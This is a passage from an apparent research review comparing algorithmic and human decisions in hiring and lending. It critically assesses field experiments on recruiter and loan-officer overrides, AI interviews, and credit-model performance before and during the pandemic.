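The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of receiving and accepting an offer if interviewed. The bandit algorithm instead picks those with the highest *plausible* chance. Suppose the prediction for one applicant is 20%, with a range of 17% to 23%. For another it is 15%, with a range of 5% to 25%, because few past applicants resembled her. The standard model picks the first applicant, while the bandit picks the second because her range extends higher. If she does well, the bandit will rate similar people higher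 in the future.

The firm never used either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how their choices would have turned out. They used three methods:

- **Interviewed applicants only.** People with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than people with low scores. How strongly screeners favored an applicant had almost no relationship with being hired.
- **Reweighting.** This method, also used in reject inference, implies that the firm would hire 32% of the standard model's picks and 27% of the bandit's, compared with 10% of the screeners' picks.
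- **Comparing strict and lenient screeners.** The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. Strict screeners' picks did no better than lenient screeners' picks, so the strict ones did not seem to be using insight that the résumé data lacked.

Private information is less of a problem for reweighting here than in lending, because the screeners saw largely the same résumés as the algorithms and never spoke to the applicants. The third method's result supports this.

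The bandit had a lower hiring rate than the standard model because it gave up some likely hires to learn about other applicants, but it also selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants. In this simulation, it could learn only from applicants the firm had actually interviewed. A higher hiring rate saves interviewers' time, but it depends on later interviewers' opinions and doesn't measure how well people work. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small group of hires. In that group, their models' scores were more closely related to both outcomes than the scores of a model that imitated the screeners.

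### The same facts, combined by formula or by judgment

Psychologists had compared formulas with human judgment for decades before these studies. In a 2013 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of two ways to combine the same test scores, interview ratings and other information about an applicant. The mechanical method uses a formula that gives each item a fixed weight, while the holistic method has a person look at everything and form an overall judgment.

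The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for holistic judgments. If applicants' performance follows a bell curve and a firm hires the fifth of applicants rated highest, its hires would perform on average 0.62 standard deviations above the average applicant with the formula and 0.39 with holistic judgment. The formulas predicted performance better than even experts who knew the job and the organization.

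One objection to such studies is that they often measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are subjective. Random errors in ratings would weaken both correlations in the same proportion, so they can't explain the gap, but supervisors' tastes might explain some of it. If supervisors overrate confident workers, a formula fitted to past ratings will give confidence too much weight and look more accurate than it is. An assessor who also overrates confident people would look more accurate too, so it isn't clear which method the ratings favor.

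The formulas in these studies can also include managers' judgment, such as an interviewer's rating. A firm can therefore use the interviewer's impression of an applicant without letting her decide how much it should count. The meta-analysis does not test information that only the manager has and that never enters the formula.

### Recruiters who overruled good advice

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, avoided both subjective ratings and selective labels by using applicants whose ability he already knew. He built job applications from an international survey that had tested adults' math skills. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each and decide whether each applicant's math ability was above a threshold. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

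Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from one of three algorithms and knew how accurate theirs was. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and adjust for differences between recruiters:

| Algorithm | Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Advice followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
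| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's main conclusion is that better AI can make people less careful, so a firm may get better results from hybrid review with a weaker algorithm. The evidence on effort is fairly strong in one respect, since recruiters with the stronger algorithm spent 11 fewer seconds on each application than those with the weaker one. But recruiters with the stronger algorithm spent about as long as those with no algorithm, so it would be as accurate to say that the weaker algorithm made people work harder.

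The evidence that the weaker algorithm led to better decisions is thin. The difference of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be chance. The difference was larger on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Some retellings overstate the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though that difference could also be chance.

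The table suggests that discretion reduced accuracy when recruiters had the stronger algorithm. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Their harmful overrides outnumbered their helpful ones by about 11 per 100 applications, while with the weaker algorithm the two were roughly equal. Even recruiters who knew that their algorithm was almost always correct overruled it in 15% of cases.

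Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. Asking them to pay more attention therefore might not have helped them find the stronger algorithm's mistakes. They might have done better if they could have interviewed the applicants.

### AI interviews with a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, changed who conducted the interview but left the hiring decision to people. Their partner, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whether to make an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment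 systems, the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications.

The firm made offers to 9.73% of applicants after AI interviews and 8.70% after human ones, an increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 17%. Among people who accepted offers, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. This suggests that recruiters had not simply become more lenient toward applicants interviewed by AI, since the extra hires should then have left sooner. A newer version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of hires.

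Many of the firm's recruiters had expected worse results. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a survey in which about 60% of them predicted lower-quality interviews with AI, and about half predicted worse retention.

The AI interviews covered more topics and drew out more of the kinds of conversation associated with job offers in human interviews. Recruiters scored these interviews higher but relied on them less, giving the language test more weight than they did for applicants they had interviewed themselves. A standardized interview with a transcript partly turns an applicant's answers into hard information, which is easier for someone who wasn't there to judge. Customer-service interviews that follow a fixed guide may be unusually well suited to this. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical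 problems.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tests whether recruiters make better choices when they can see an AI's assessment but are free to ignore it. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, while others also saw the AI's report on the applicant's skills. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

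Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The recruiters who saw the report chose people with lower résumé scores because they had better information from another source, which is how discretion is supposed to work. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.5 points and only 140 finalists. Two of the four researchers also have ties to the company that runs the AI interviews.

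Their second experiment was closer to a test of overrides. For one junior engineering job, the AI gave a "pass" label to 287 applicants, but the recruiter could still shortlist anyone. Recruiters concentrated on people who had passed the AI interview. Their finalists passed the hiring manager's interview 20 percentage points more often than finalists from the ordinary process, but with 35 finalists in each group the difference could be chance. Three-quarters of those invited never completed the AI interview, which also changed the pool recruiters could choose from. Aka and colleagues note that in a field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a recorded interview assessed by AI especially deterred the most qualified applicants.

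*AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a trial, registered in August 2026, that may provide more evidence. An AI tool assesses some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final review, and the trial will measure the quality of the employees the recruiters choose.

### Which results concern discretion itself

Cowgill's random draw is the most direct test of discretion among these studies because it reversed some of the screeners' rejections. Its results support limiting high-side overrides by people who have only read a résumé. Dell'Acqua's results are also relevant because they show what recruiters lost by overruling an algorithm.

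Li and colleagues' estimates and the meta-analysis show that a model or formula can predict better than people who have much the same facts. That is a good reason to use a score, but it doesn't settle whether a manager who has met the applicant should be able to overrule it. The AI interview experiments changed what recruiters knew but left the decision to them. A direct test would let randomly chosen managers overrule a score after an interview and require the others to follow it.

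## Lending experiments: people, models and the two together

One lending experiment comes close to the direct test missing from the hiring studies. It gave randomly chosen lenders an easy way to adjust a model's recommendation and gave the others only the recommendation. Another removed people from half of a car lender's decisions. In two more, people reviewed an algorithm's recommendations while researchers varied what the reviewers could see.

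### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the US began using software that could underwrite a loan without a person. It kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the software or a person with equal probability. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the results. About 2 million applications were randomly assigned, leading to roughly 140,000 loans.

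The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 cents per dollar lent, and the software's loans earned 2.7 cents more, a gain of 10.2%. The software's loans had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 6.8% from about 23.5%, and interest rates 0.44 points higher, on an average of about 19%. Higher rates usually go with more defaults, because the payments are harder to meet and safer borrowers can find cheaper loans, so the software's combination of higher rates and fewer defaults is impressive.

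When Jansen and colleagues adjusted for the borrower's credit score and debts, the car and the dealer, the default gap grew to 2.1 points and the profit gap was still 2.4 points, so the software was not simply picking borrowers who looked safer on paper.

Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated their profit. For each month, they multiplied the chance of default in that month by what the lender would have collected by then, including from reselling the car. They added these amounts to the value of all the payments times the chance of no default, then subtracted the amount lent. The estimates depend on a model of default, but they don't seem to explain the profit gap, which was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the data.

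This measure leaves out underwriters' wages, so it probably understates the savings from automation. It also measures profit per dollar lent rather than total profit, which depends on how many loans each side made. A cautious underwriter can earn more per loan but make fewer loans.

### How the underwriters set their prices

Jansen and colleagues explain that the human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, with the same interest rate for everyone in a tier. The software predicted each applicant's chance of default by putting the risk factors into an equation that the lender had estimated by regression.

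Pricing loans in tiers can be costly because lenders compete for these loans. Suppose this lender offers its best rate, 15%, to anyone whose debt payments take up to 40% of income, while a competitor stops at 35%. A borrower at 39% gets offers of 15% from this lender and 17% from the competitor, so this lender wins the loan. A borrower at 20% gets 15% from both, so this lender wins only some of those loans. As a result, the lender's best tier fills up with borrowers near the 40% limit, who are the riskiest in that tier.

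The experiment therefore compares two whole processes that differ in more than human judgment. People might have done nearly as well as the software if they had been required to quote the equation's price, and the software might have done little better than the people if it had applied the tiers.

The gap between people and software was especially wide near one of the lender's limits. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value (for example, more than $12,500 on a $10,000 car) and charged more for them. An underwriter who wanted to win the loan could make a more attractive offer just below 125%.

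The loans people made just below the limit went to borrowers with lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies, and at unusually low interest rates. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the loans people made. The profit gap was 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for loans with nearby loan-to-value ratios.

Jansen and colleagues see this as a sign of an agency problem, in which underwriters wanted to win loans even when the lender would have been better off losing them. That is plausible, and staff at some lenders go further and alter an application's figures to get it past a limit. But the limit itself could produce some of the pattern, because even an underwriter with no interest in volume would quote lower prices just below 125% and so win more loans there.

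The software also had a larger advantage on complex loans, meaning those whose outcomes are hard to predict. For borrowers with both low credit scores and high debts relative to income, its profit advantage was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. On simple, low-risk loans, people and software performed about equally well.

This seems to contradict the usual argument for soft information, that a person should add most when the file is hard to interpret. But this lender bought its loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, so its underwriters had little chance to get to know the borrowers and little extra information to help them with the harder files. The comparison might also differ in a shock like the pandemic, when past loans are a poorer guide to new ones.

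### A slider for trade creditors

Trade creditors are suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. They often know things about a customer that a bank doesn't, because they take its orders and visit its premises. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 trade creditors, all clients of the credit information company Credit2B. Credit2B uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay late, then turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line.

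In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider on Credit2B's website. It started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could move it toward "conservative" or "aggressive" to reflect private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

Suppliers without the slider still had some discretion. Before the experiment, the amount they lent differed from the recommended line by about half on average. Some had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's approval. Many needed a Credit2B report to document each loan. The slider changed the credit line on the report, so a supplier could depart from the model without breaking its procedures. The experiment therefore tests the effect of *more* discretion and of encouragement, since an email and a webinar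 urged suppliers to use what they knew.

The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. Their total lending hardly changed. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, shifting credit from the safest customers toward those with lower scores.

Some of these changes probably reflected private information. Suppliers had written a comment about 18% of the customers for whom they departed a lot from the model, but only 6% of those for whom they departed little. One supplier wrote, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Suppliers also departed further from the model for newer customers. They told the researchers that they investigate a customer most carefully at the start, when the model has few transactions to learn from.

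The researchers then followed the customers for two months. They measured late payment by how much of the lending that was on schedule in one month became overdue in the next, and credit quality by a score from Experian, which does not use Credit2B's lending data. The table shows how the slider group's results changed relative to the other suppliers':

| Customers | Late payment | Experian score (out of 100) |
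|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0% | +2.8 |
| Private firms without social media | −17.8% | +3.9 |
| Private firms on social media | −4.5% | +1.0 |
| Publicly traded firms | −1.3% | +0.4 |
| Firms with few suppliers | −5.1% | +0.5 |
| Firms with many suppliers | +24.9% | −0.8 |

Only the results in the first two rows are clearly distinguishable from chance. Private firms without social media are the most opaque group, because they publish neither accounts nor much news. For other private firms and public firms, suppliers with extra discretion did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that models now use enough unconventional data to replace some of what lenders used to learn from relationships. This fits Cornée's finding that soft information was worth more when borrowers were opaque.

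The evidence on competition is weaker. Late payment rose among customers with many suppliers, but the result is only borderline statistically significant, and the drop in their Experian score could easily be due to chance. Their Credit2B score fell clearly, by 1.2 points, though that score may partly reflect the suppliers' own changes in lending. The late-payment estimates are also hard to reconcile. Every customer has either few or many suppliers, yet the estimates for both groups, −5.1% and +24.9%, are above the overall figure of −13.0%.

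If discretion did lead suppliers to accept slower payers, it may still have been good business, because suppliers earn money by selling goods and Credit2B's model predicts only late payment. Orders rose more for suppliers with the slider, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to almost a fourfold increase. It also covers all of a supplier's orders, so it can't show whether the increase came from the contested customers.

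Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and late payment here can mean being a few days overdue. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. An automated search did find that lending changed most among private firms with little social media and several suppliers, but it did not test whether those changes improved outcomes. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

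### More information and the algorithm's reasons

The suppliers brought outside knowledge to their decisions, but people who have only the applicant's file could still help if they notice errors in the algorithm's assessment of it. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested this in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators saw, whether they worked with an algorithm, and whether the algorithm's recommendations came with explanations.

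Lu's business school describes the two levels of information in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*. The smaller file had 12 common items, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other microlenders. The larger one added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, purchases of alcohol and tobacco, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals. The school gives these default rates:

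| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it used AI | Its usual file | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Larger file | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone | Larger file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the algorithm and its explanations | Larger file | 3.1% |

People improved on the algorithm's decisions only when they had both the larger file and the explanations. Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to "rethinking", in which an explanation draws the evaluator's attention to one fact and the evaluator connects it with another they had overlooked.

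Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing a woman a loan partly because she often visits a hospital, which it associates with illness and missed payments. An evaluator who reads that explanation may look back through the file and see that she is a nurse. Without the explanation, the evaluator would not know which of about 70 items to check. If the file had only 12 items, it might not show that she is a nurse. This kind of rethinking also reduced a gender gap in the decisions.

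The drop from 5.2% to 3.1% is convincing evidence of better judgment only if the evaluators approved about as many applicants as the algorithm did, since refusing more people would also lower the default rate. The 12.8% figure should be read more cautiously because it comes from an earlier period, and the company's applicants may have changed since then.

### Knowing when to disagree

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026) examined which overrides produce such gains. Evaluators worked with an algorithm on loan applications in four conditions, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the benefit varied between conditions. This result is more favorable than Lu and Zhang's, in which people added value in only one combination. The studies share two researchers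 and a similar design, so they support each other less than two independent studies would.

The algorithm was already accurate, so most overrides would have replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. Suppose it decides 90 of 100 applications correctly. One evaluator overrules five decisions, four of which were wrong, and raises the total to 93. Another overrules 30, including eight of the ten wrong ones. She corrects twice as many errors but also reverses 22 correct decisions, so the total falls to 76. If all errors are equally serious, overruling helps only when the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules.

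A bad loan usually costs a lender more than a good one earns, so overriding a model to approve an applicant (a low-side override) has to meet a higher standard than overriding it to refuse one. Yet in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that showing evaluators the rationale helped mainly by reducing wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals. This claim depends on how well the researchers could determine which refused applicants would have repaid, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

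The evaluators did best when they responded to what Wang and colleagues call the algorithm's "self-contradiction", where the reasons behind a recommendation conflict. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant and list as its main factors a steady income, a small loan relative to that income and heavy spending on online games. The first two favor approval, so the evaluator can examine whether the third should outweigh them. The conflict may also be a sign that the algorithm is less reliable for this applicant.

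Self-contradiction made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and helped them disagree in the right cases. General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but no improvement. An evaluator who always gives more weight to home ownership than the algorithm does will regularly overrule it, whether or not it has made a mistake.

Lu also says that showing the rationale made overrides more selective without substantially increasing their number. This may help explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters gained so little from a good algorithm. They knew how accurate it was overall, but an accuracy rate doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

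### Why removing people and adding them can both help

The car-loan underwriters had only the guidelines, not the equation's estimate, so the study shows what the lender gained by replacing that process. It can't show whether underwriters' overrides of the equation would have helped, so its results don't conflict with the others. In the Credit2B experiment, all the suppliers had a model's recommendation, and the experiment measured what changed when some of them could depart from it more easily. The experiments by Lu and Zhang and by Wang and colleagues changed the information people had when they reviewed a recommendation.

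Lu and Zhang's default rates show how both kinds of result could occur at the same company. The algorithm alone had about half the default rate of evaluators alone, which resembles the car lender's result. The rate fell further when evaluators worked with the algorithm and its explanations. If approval rates were similar, replacing evaluators with the algorithm accounts for 5.4 percentage points of the 7.5-point improvement, and combining the two accounts for the other 2.1.

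The suppliers sometimes had information that the model lacked, such as a rumor about a lost customer, while the microloan evaluators mostly caught mistakes in how the algorithm used information it already had. A company could eventually correct many of those mistakes by improving the algorithm, so the evaluators' advantage may shrink. The suppliers' advantage should last longer, at least for customers about whom little public information exists.

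The car lender could test whether its underwriters have either advantage by adding a third group to its random draw. Underwriters in that group would see the equation's price and the reasons for it, and could change the price if they disagreed. The lender would also need to make sure they had no incentive to win a loan at any price. Otherwise, it would again be unable to distinguish poor judgment from an agency problem.

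## Officers reviewing machine-learning credit models in working lenders

Some lenders have had officers review a model's recommendations for a year or more, much longer than most experiments run. Their records cover thousands of real decisions. But researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the model had decided alone, and the results depend heavily on how they make that estimate.

### Why a model made better use of the same file

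Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, compared a model with officers at the Chinese small-business lender where officers gather soft information by phone. The loans averaged about 55,000 yuan ($8,000). All borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, so after approving an applicant, an officer mainly had to decide how much to lend. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, and Liu had all 70 recorded facts about each applicant that were available to the officers.

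Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used it to reassign the loan amounts among the other borrowers. Within each month, the borrower the model rated safest was assigned the largest loan the officers had made, the next safest got the next largest, and so on, with no one getting more than they had requested. The lender would have lent almost the same total to the same people, but its profit would have risen from 15.6% of the amount lent to 21.5%. Changing the size of a loan may change how the borrower repays, but Liu argues that these effects roughly cancel out across borrowers.

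An ordinary linear regression using the same facts would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers, who also had information from their phone calls. The better model could account for interactions between facts, such as education mattering more in one industry than in another. It used 147 of the 205 variables in the file (counting each category separately), while each officer used between 25 and 56 and mostly added them up.

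Officers also overreacted to strikingly bad figures, such as a large drop in cash flow. These figures were a warning sign, since 28% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 16% of other borrowers. But officers cut loans to borrowers with such figures by more than the risk justified, and officers with more experience were no better.

The same bad news led officers to investigate. They spent 13% more time on these borrowers, and the part of their decisions that the file couldn't explain predicted repayment better than it did for other borrowers. If a lender hid alarming figures from its officers, they might therefore read the file more accurately but make fewer useful phone calls.

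Officers ranked medium-risk borrowers about as well as the model did and had the most trouble with the safest and riskiest borrowers. The judges Rambachan studied showed a similar pattern.

### A lender that brought officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired new officers to make the final decisions with the AI's advice.

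It did this mainly to make more loans. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more, and it rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow.

The AI now analyzes more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, interest rate and term. An officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who handled the application, then decides. In the study's 18,490 loans from 2024, officers approved an average of 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. Officers also allowed eight more months for repayment.

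The AI had recommended denying 61% of these loans, so most of the approvals were low-side overrides. (This isn't the OCC's low-side rate, which also counts rejected applicants.)

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes lowered profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers raised profit on 52% of loans, but some large losses pulled down the average. Even after the researchers limited the most extreme values, the effects ranged from a loss of 27% to a gain of 11%.

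### Estimating what the AI would have earned

In one of the study's examples, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with the AI's smaller credit line, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule, and the lender would have made 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.4% of the amount lent.

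In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects that this method assumes the borrower would be equally likely to default on either loan. Suppose an officer doubles a loan from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, the borrower can't keep up with the larger payments, and the lender loses 80,000. The method assumes that the smaller loan would also have failed and lost 40,000, so it attributes only the other 40,000 to the officer's decision. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan and earned the lender 8,000, the decision cost the lender 88,000. The method could also undervalue an officer's decision if the lower rate and longer term the officer set saved a borrower from default.

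The main estimate has a further problem with loans that the AI recommended denying. The lender would not have made these loans if it had followed the AI's advice, but the estimate counts the profit from making them on the AI's terms as part of the AI's performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some borrowers might have refused those interest rates. Their conclusions about when officers do well did not change when they used the average rate on other loans instead. But neither calculation shows whether the lender gained from low-side overrides, which it hired the officers to make.

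The study also leaves out everyone the officers rejected, so it can't be used to evaluate high-side overrides, in which officers reject applicants the AI approved. Liu suggests that the lender report how common these are. If the figure were below 5%, the omission would matter little, but at 20% or 30% the results would need stronger caveats.

### When officers did better or worse

The average loss of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence on whether the lender should keep its officers. Chen and colleagues focus more on what made an officer's contribution larger or smaller. They used officers' written comments to identify soft information, and other records to identify personal ties, pressure to meet targets, complexity and fatigue.

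In July 2024, the lender also introduced a formal evaluation policy. It gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months. Before that, loan quality had played a less explicit part. The table shows the difference in officers' contribution to profit between loans with and without each characteristic, in percentage points of the amount lent:

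| Characteristic of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Long comment | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.05 | −1.58 | −0.40* |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
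| Officer has little experience with the industry | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Approved during the busiest hours | −0.24 | about 0* | −0.65 |

*Could easily be due to chance.

One comment about family support noted that a borrower in food processing had a son who was willing to help pay the interest. Another comment, about a lawsuit, explained that the borrower was the plaintiff. An AI might count any lawsuit as a bad sign, but an officer can find out in half an hour which side the borrower is on.

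Soft information was more strongly associated with profit after July, and the apparent cost of favoring people from the same province shrank. But the cost of falling behind colleagues grew, perhaps because approval numbers still made up half of the evaluation. Complexity and busy hours also did more harm, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the extra thought needed to judge loan quality.

The new policy applied to all officers at once, so other changes in the second half of the year, such as the officers' greater experience, could explain some of these differences. The study also excludes loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more later loans than earlier ones.

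Family support and ties to the same province both had larger effects among low-side overrides than when the AI had recommended approval. This fits Frankel's model, in which both information and bias lead to exceptions.

The effects of fatigue are less certain. Loans approved during busy hours or in the half hour before dinner were less profitable, but neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance once the researchers controlled for all the other characteristics. However, *Making Sense of Soft Information* also found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy.

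Some of these results could reflect the borrower's risk more than the officer's judgment. Suppose an officer doubles every loan the AI recommends without looking at the file. The method will attribute to the officer the extra profit from borrowers who repay and the extra losses from those who don't. If borrowers with other debts default more often, the officer will appear to handle complex cases badly despite treating everyone the same.

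One measure of personal ties has a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues suspect a friendship between the officer and the customer officer when the final interest rate is no higher than the one the customer officer suggested. Officers' contribution to profit was 0.93 points lower on these loans, but a lower rate reduces profit whatever the reason.

### Whether LendingClub chose borrowers for review at random

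Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, study LendingClub, an American platform that arranged loans between individuals. LendingClub's algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and staff verified some borrowers' information. They compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using data from 2007 to 2020.

Verified borrowers paid higher rates, and the extra interest helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Higher payments can cause defaults, so the researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate that effect from better judgment of risk. They conclude that reviewers mostly identified risks the algorithm had missed, although reviewers may also have raised some rates out of caution.

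This conclusion relies on LendingClub having chosen borrowers for verification at random. LendingClub explains in *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* that its statistical models use hundreds of data points to flag applications that need more confirmation. It conducts random checks only "at times", for testing and analysis. It had verified the income or income source for 69.6% of the loans it had issued since 2008. Bank Innovation's *Nearly a third of Lending Club borrowers income is not verified* gives a similar figure of about 71% for the first nine months of 2015. Much of this verification was probably not random.

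Matching borrowers on their recorded profiles doesn't solve this problem if LendingClub's models used information that the researchers lacked. Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score and debts and report the same income, but that income is unusually high for one borrower's job. A model might flag her for verification and also charge her a higher rate. If such borrowers default more often, verified borrowers will have both higher rates and more defaults, even if no reviewer changed a rate.

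Verification can also add new information. LendingClub may ask for pay stubs or tax forms, and a reviewer may discover that an applicant earns $60,000, not $90,000. Woo and colleagues argue that people interpreted the *same* information differently from the algorithm, but a document check would not show that. A better test would use only the random checks and compare each borrower's rate before and after the review.

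### Car loans before and after the pandemic began

A model trained on past loans may become less accurate when the economy changes suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, tests this with American car loans from before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The data show whether software or a person underwrote each loan. The credit analysts in this study assess the applications that the software passes on to them. They don't review the software's recommendation in detail or have full access to the factors behind it.

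Lenders usually send analysts the harder applications, so simply comparing default rates on analyst-reviewed and automated loans would be unfair to the analysts. Khoei found that Nissan's and Volkswagen's lending arms became sharply more likely to automate the review of a loan above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. These thresholds affect who reviews an application and aren't cutoffs for approval. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 should be almost equally risky, so a difference in their default rates could show the effect of automation.

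Crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by about 8.5 percentage points before the pandemic and 5.6 points after it began. If defaults in the later period were 0.5 points higher just above the thresholds, the extra automated loans would need a default rate about 9 points higher (0.5 / 0.056) to explain the difference.

Before the pandemic, Khoei found no statistically significant difference between automated and manual loans. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to manual ones by 3.6 points within 12 months of the loan, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36. Khoei argues that analysts could anticipate layoffs and discount credit scores that government relief had inflated, while the software needed new repayment data before it could adjust.

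The earlier result is weak evidence that the two methods performed equally well. The estimate for defaults within 24 months has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and only about 2% of the loans defaulted.

The later result may come from a general fall in defaults. Khoei's averages imply that the 24-month default rate near the thresholds fell by about three-quarters, from 2.1% for loans made before the pandemic began to roughly 0.6% for later loans. For the earlier loans, the rate was 2.5% just below the thresholds and 1.8% just above, partly because borrowers above the thresholds had better scores. If both rates fell by three-quarters, the gap would shrink from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2, even if automation worked as well as before.

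Khoei's equation lets default risk vary with the credit score, but it assumes that this relationship stayed the same after the pandemic began. It could therefore attribute the 0.5-point change in the gap to automation. That would produce an estimate of about 9 points, as in the calculation above, which is close to the one Khoei reports. A simple check would be to let the relationship change after the pandemic began.

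Khoei also used about 4.5 million loans to compare fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. Defaults within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the others, with the largest increases among borrowers with low credit scores. But before the pandemic, the default rate was only 0.4% at the fully automated lenders and 2.5% at the others. If both rates had fallen by three-quarters, the rate at the fully automated lenders would still have risen by 1.6 points relative to the others. Khoei adjusts for changes over time among borrowers with different scores and incomes, which should partly correct for this.

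The gap near the thresholds narrowed when Khoei followed the loans for a third year after the pandemic began. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models, but a return to normal default rates could also explain it. These estimates are not strong evidence that analysts adapted faster than software, though they may well have.

### Online lenders in March 2020

Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, study a platform that connects small businesses with online lenders, which relied on statistical models and hard information. In March 2020, applications more than doubled and applicants' credit quality improved, but by late March the number of loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak. The terms of the remaining offers barely changed, even for applicants more exposed to the pandemic. Many lenders then stopped lending on the platform, while banks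 continued to lend.

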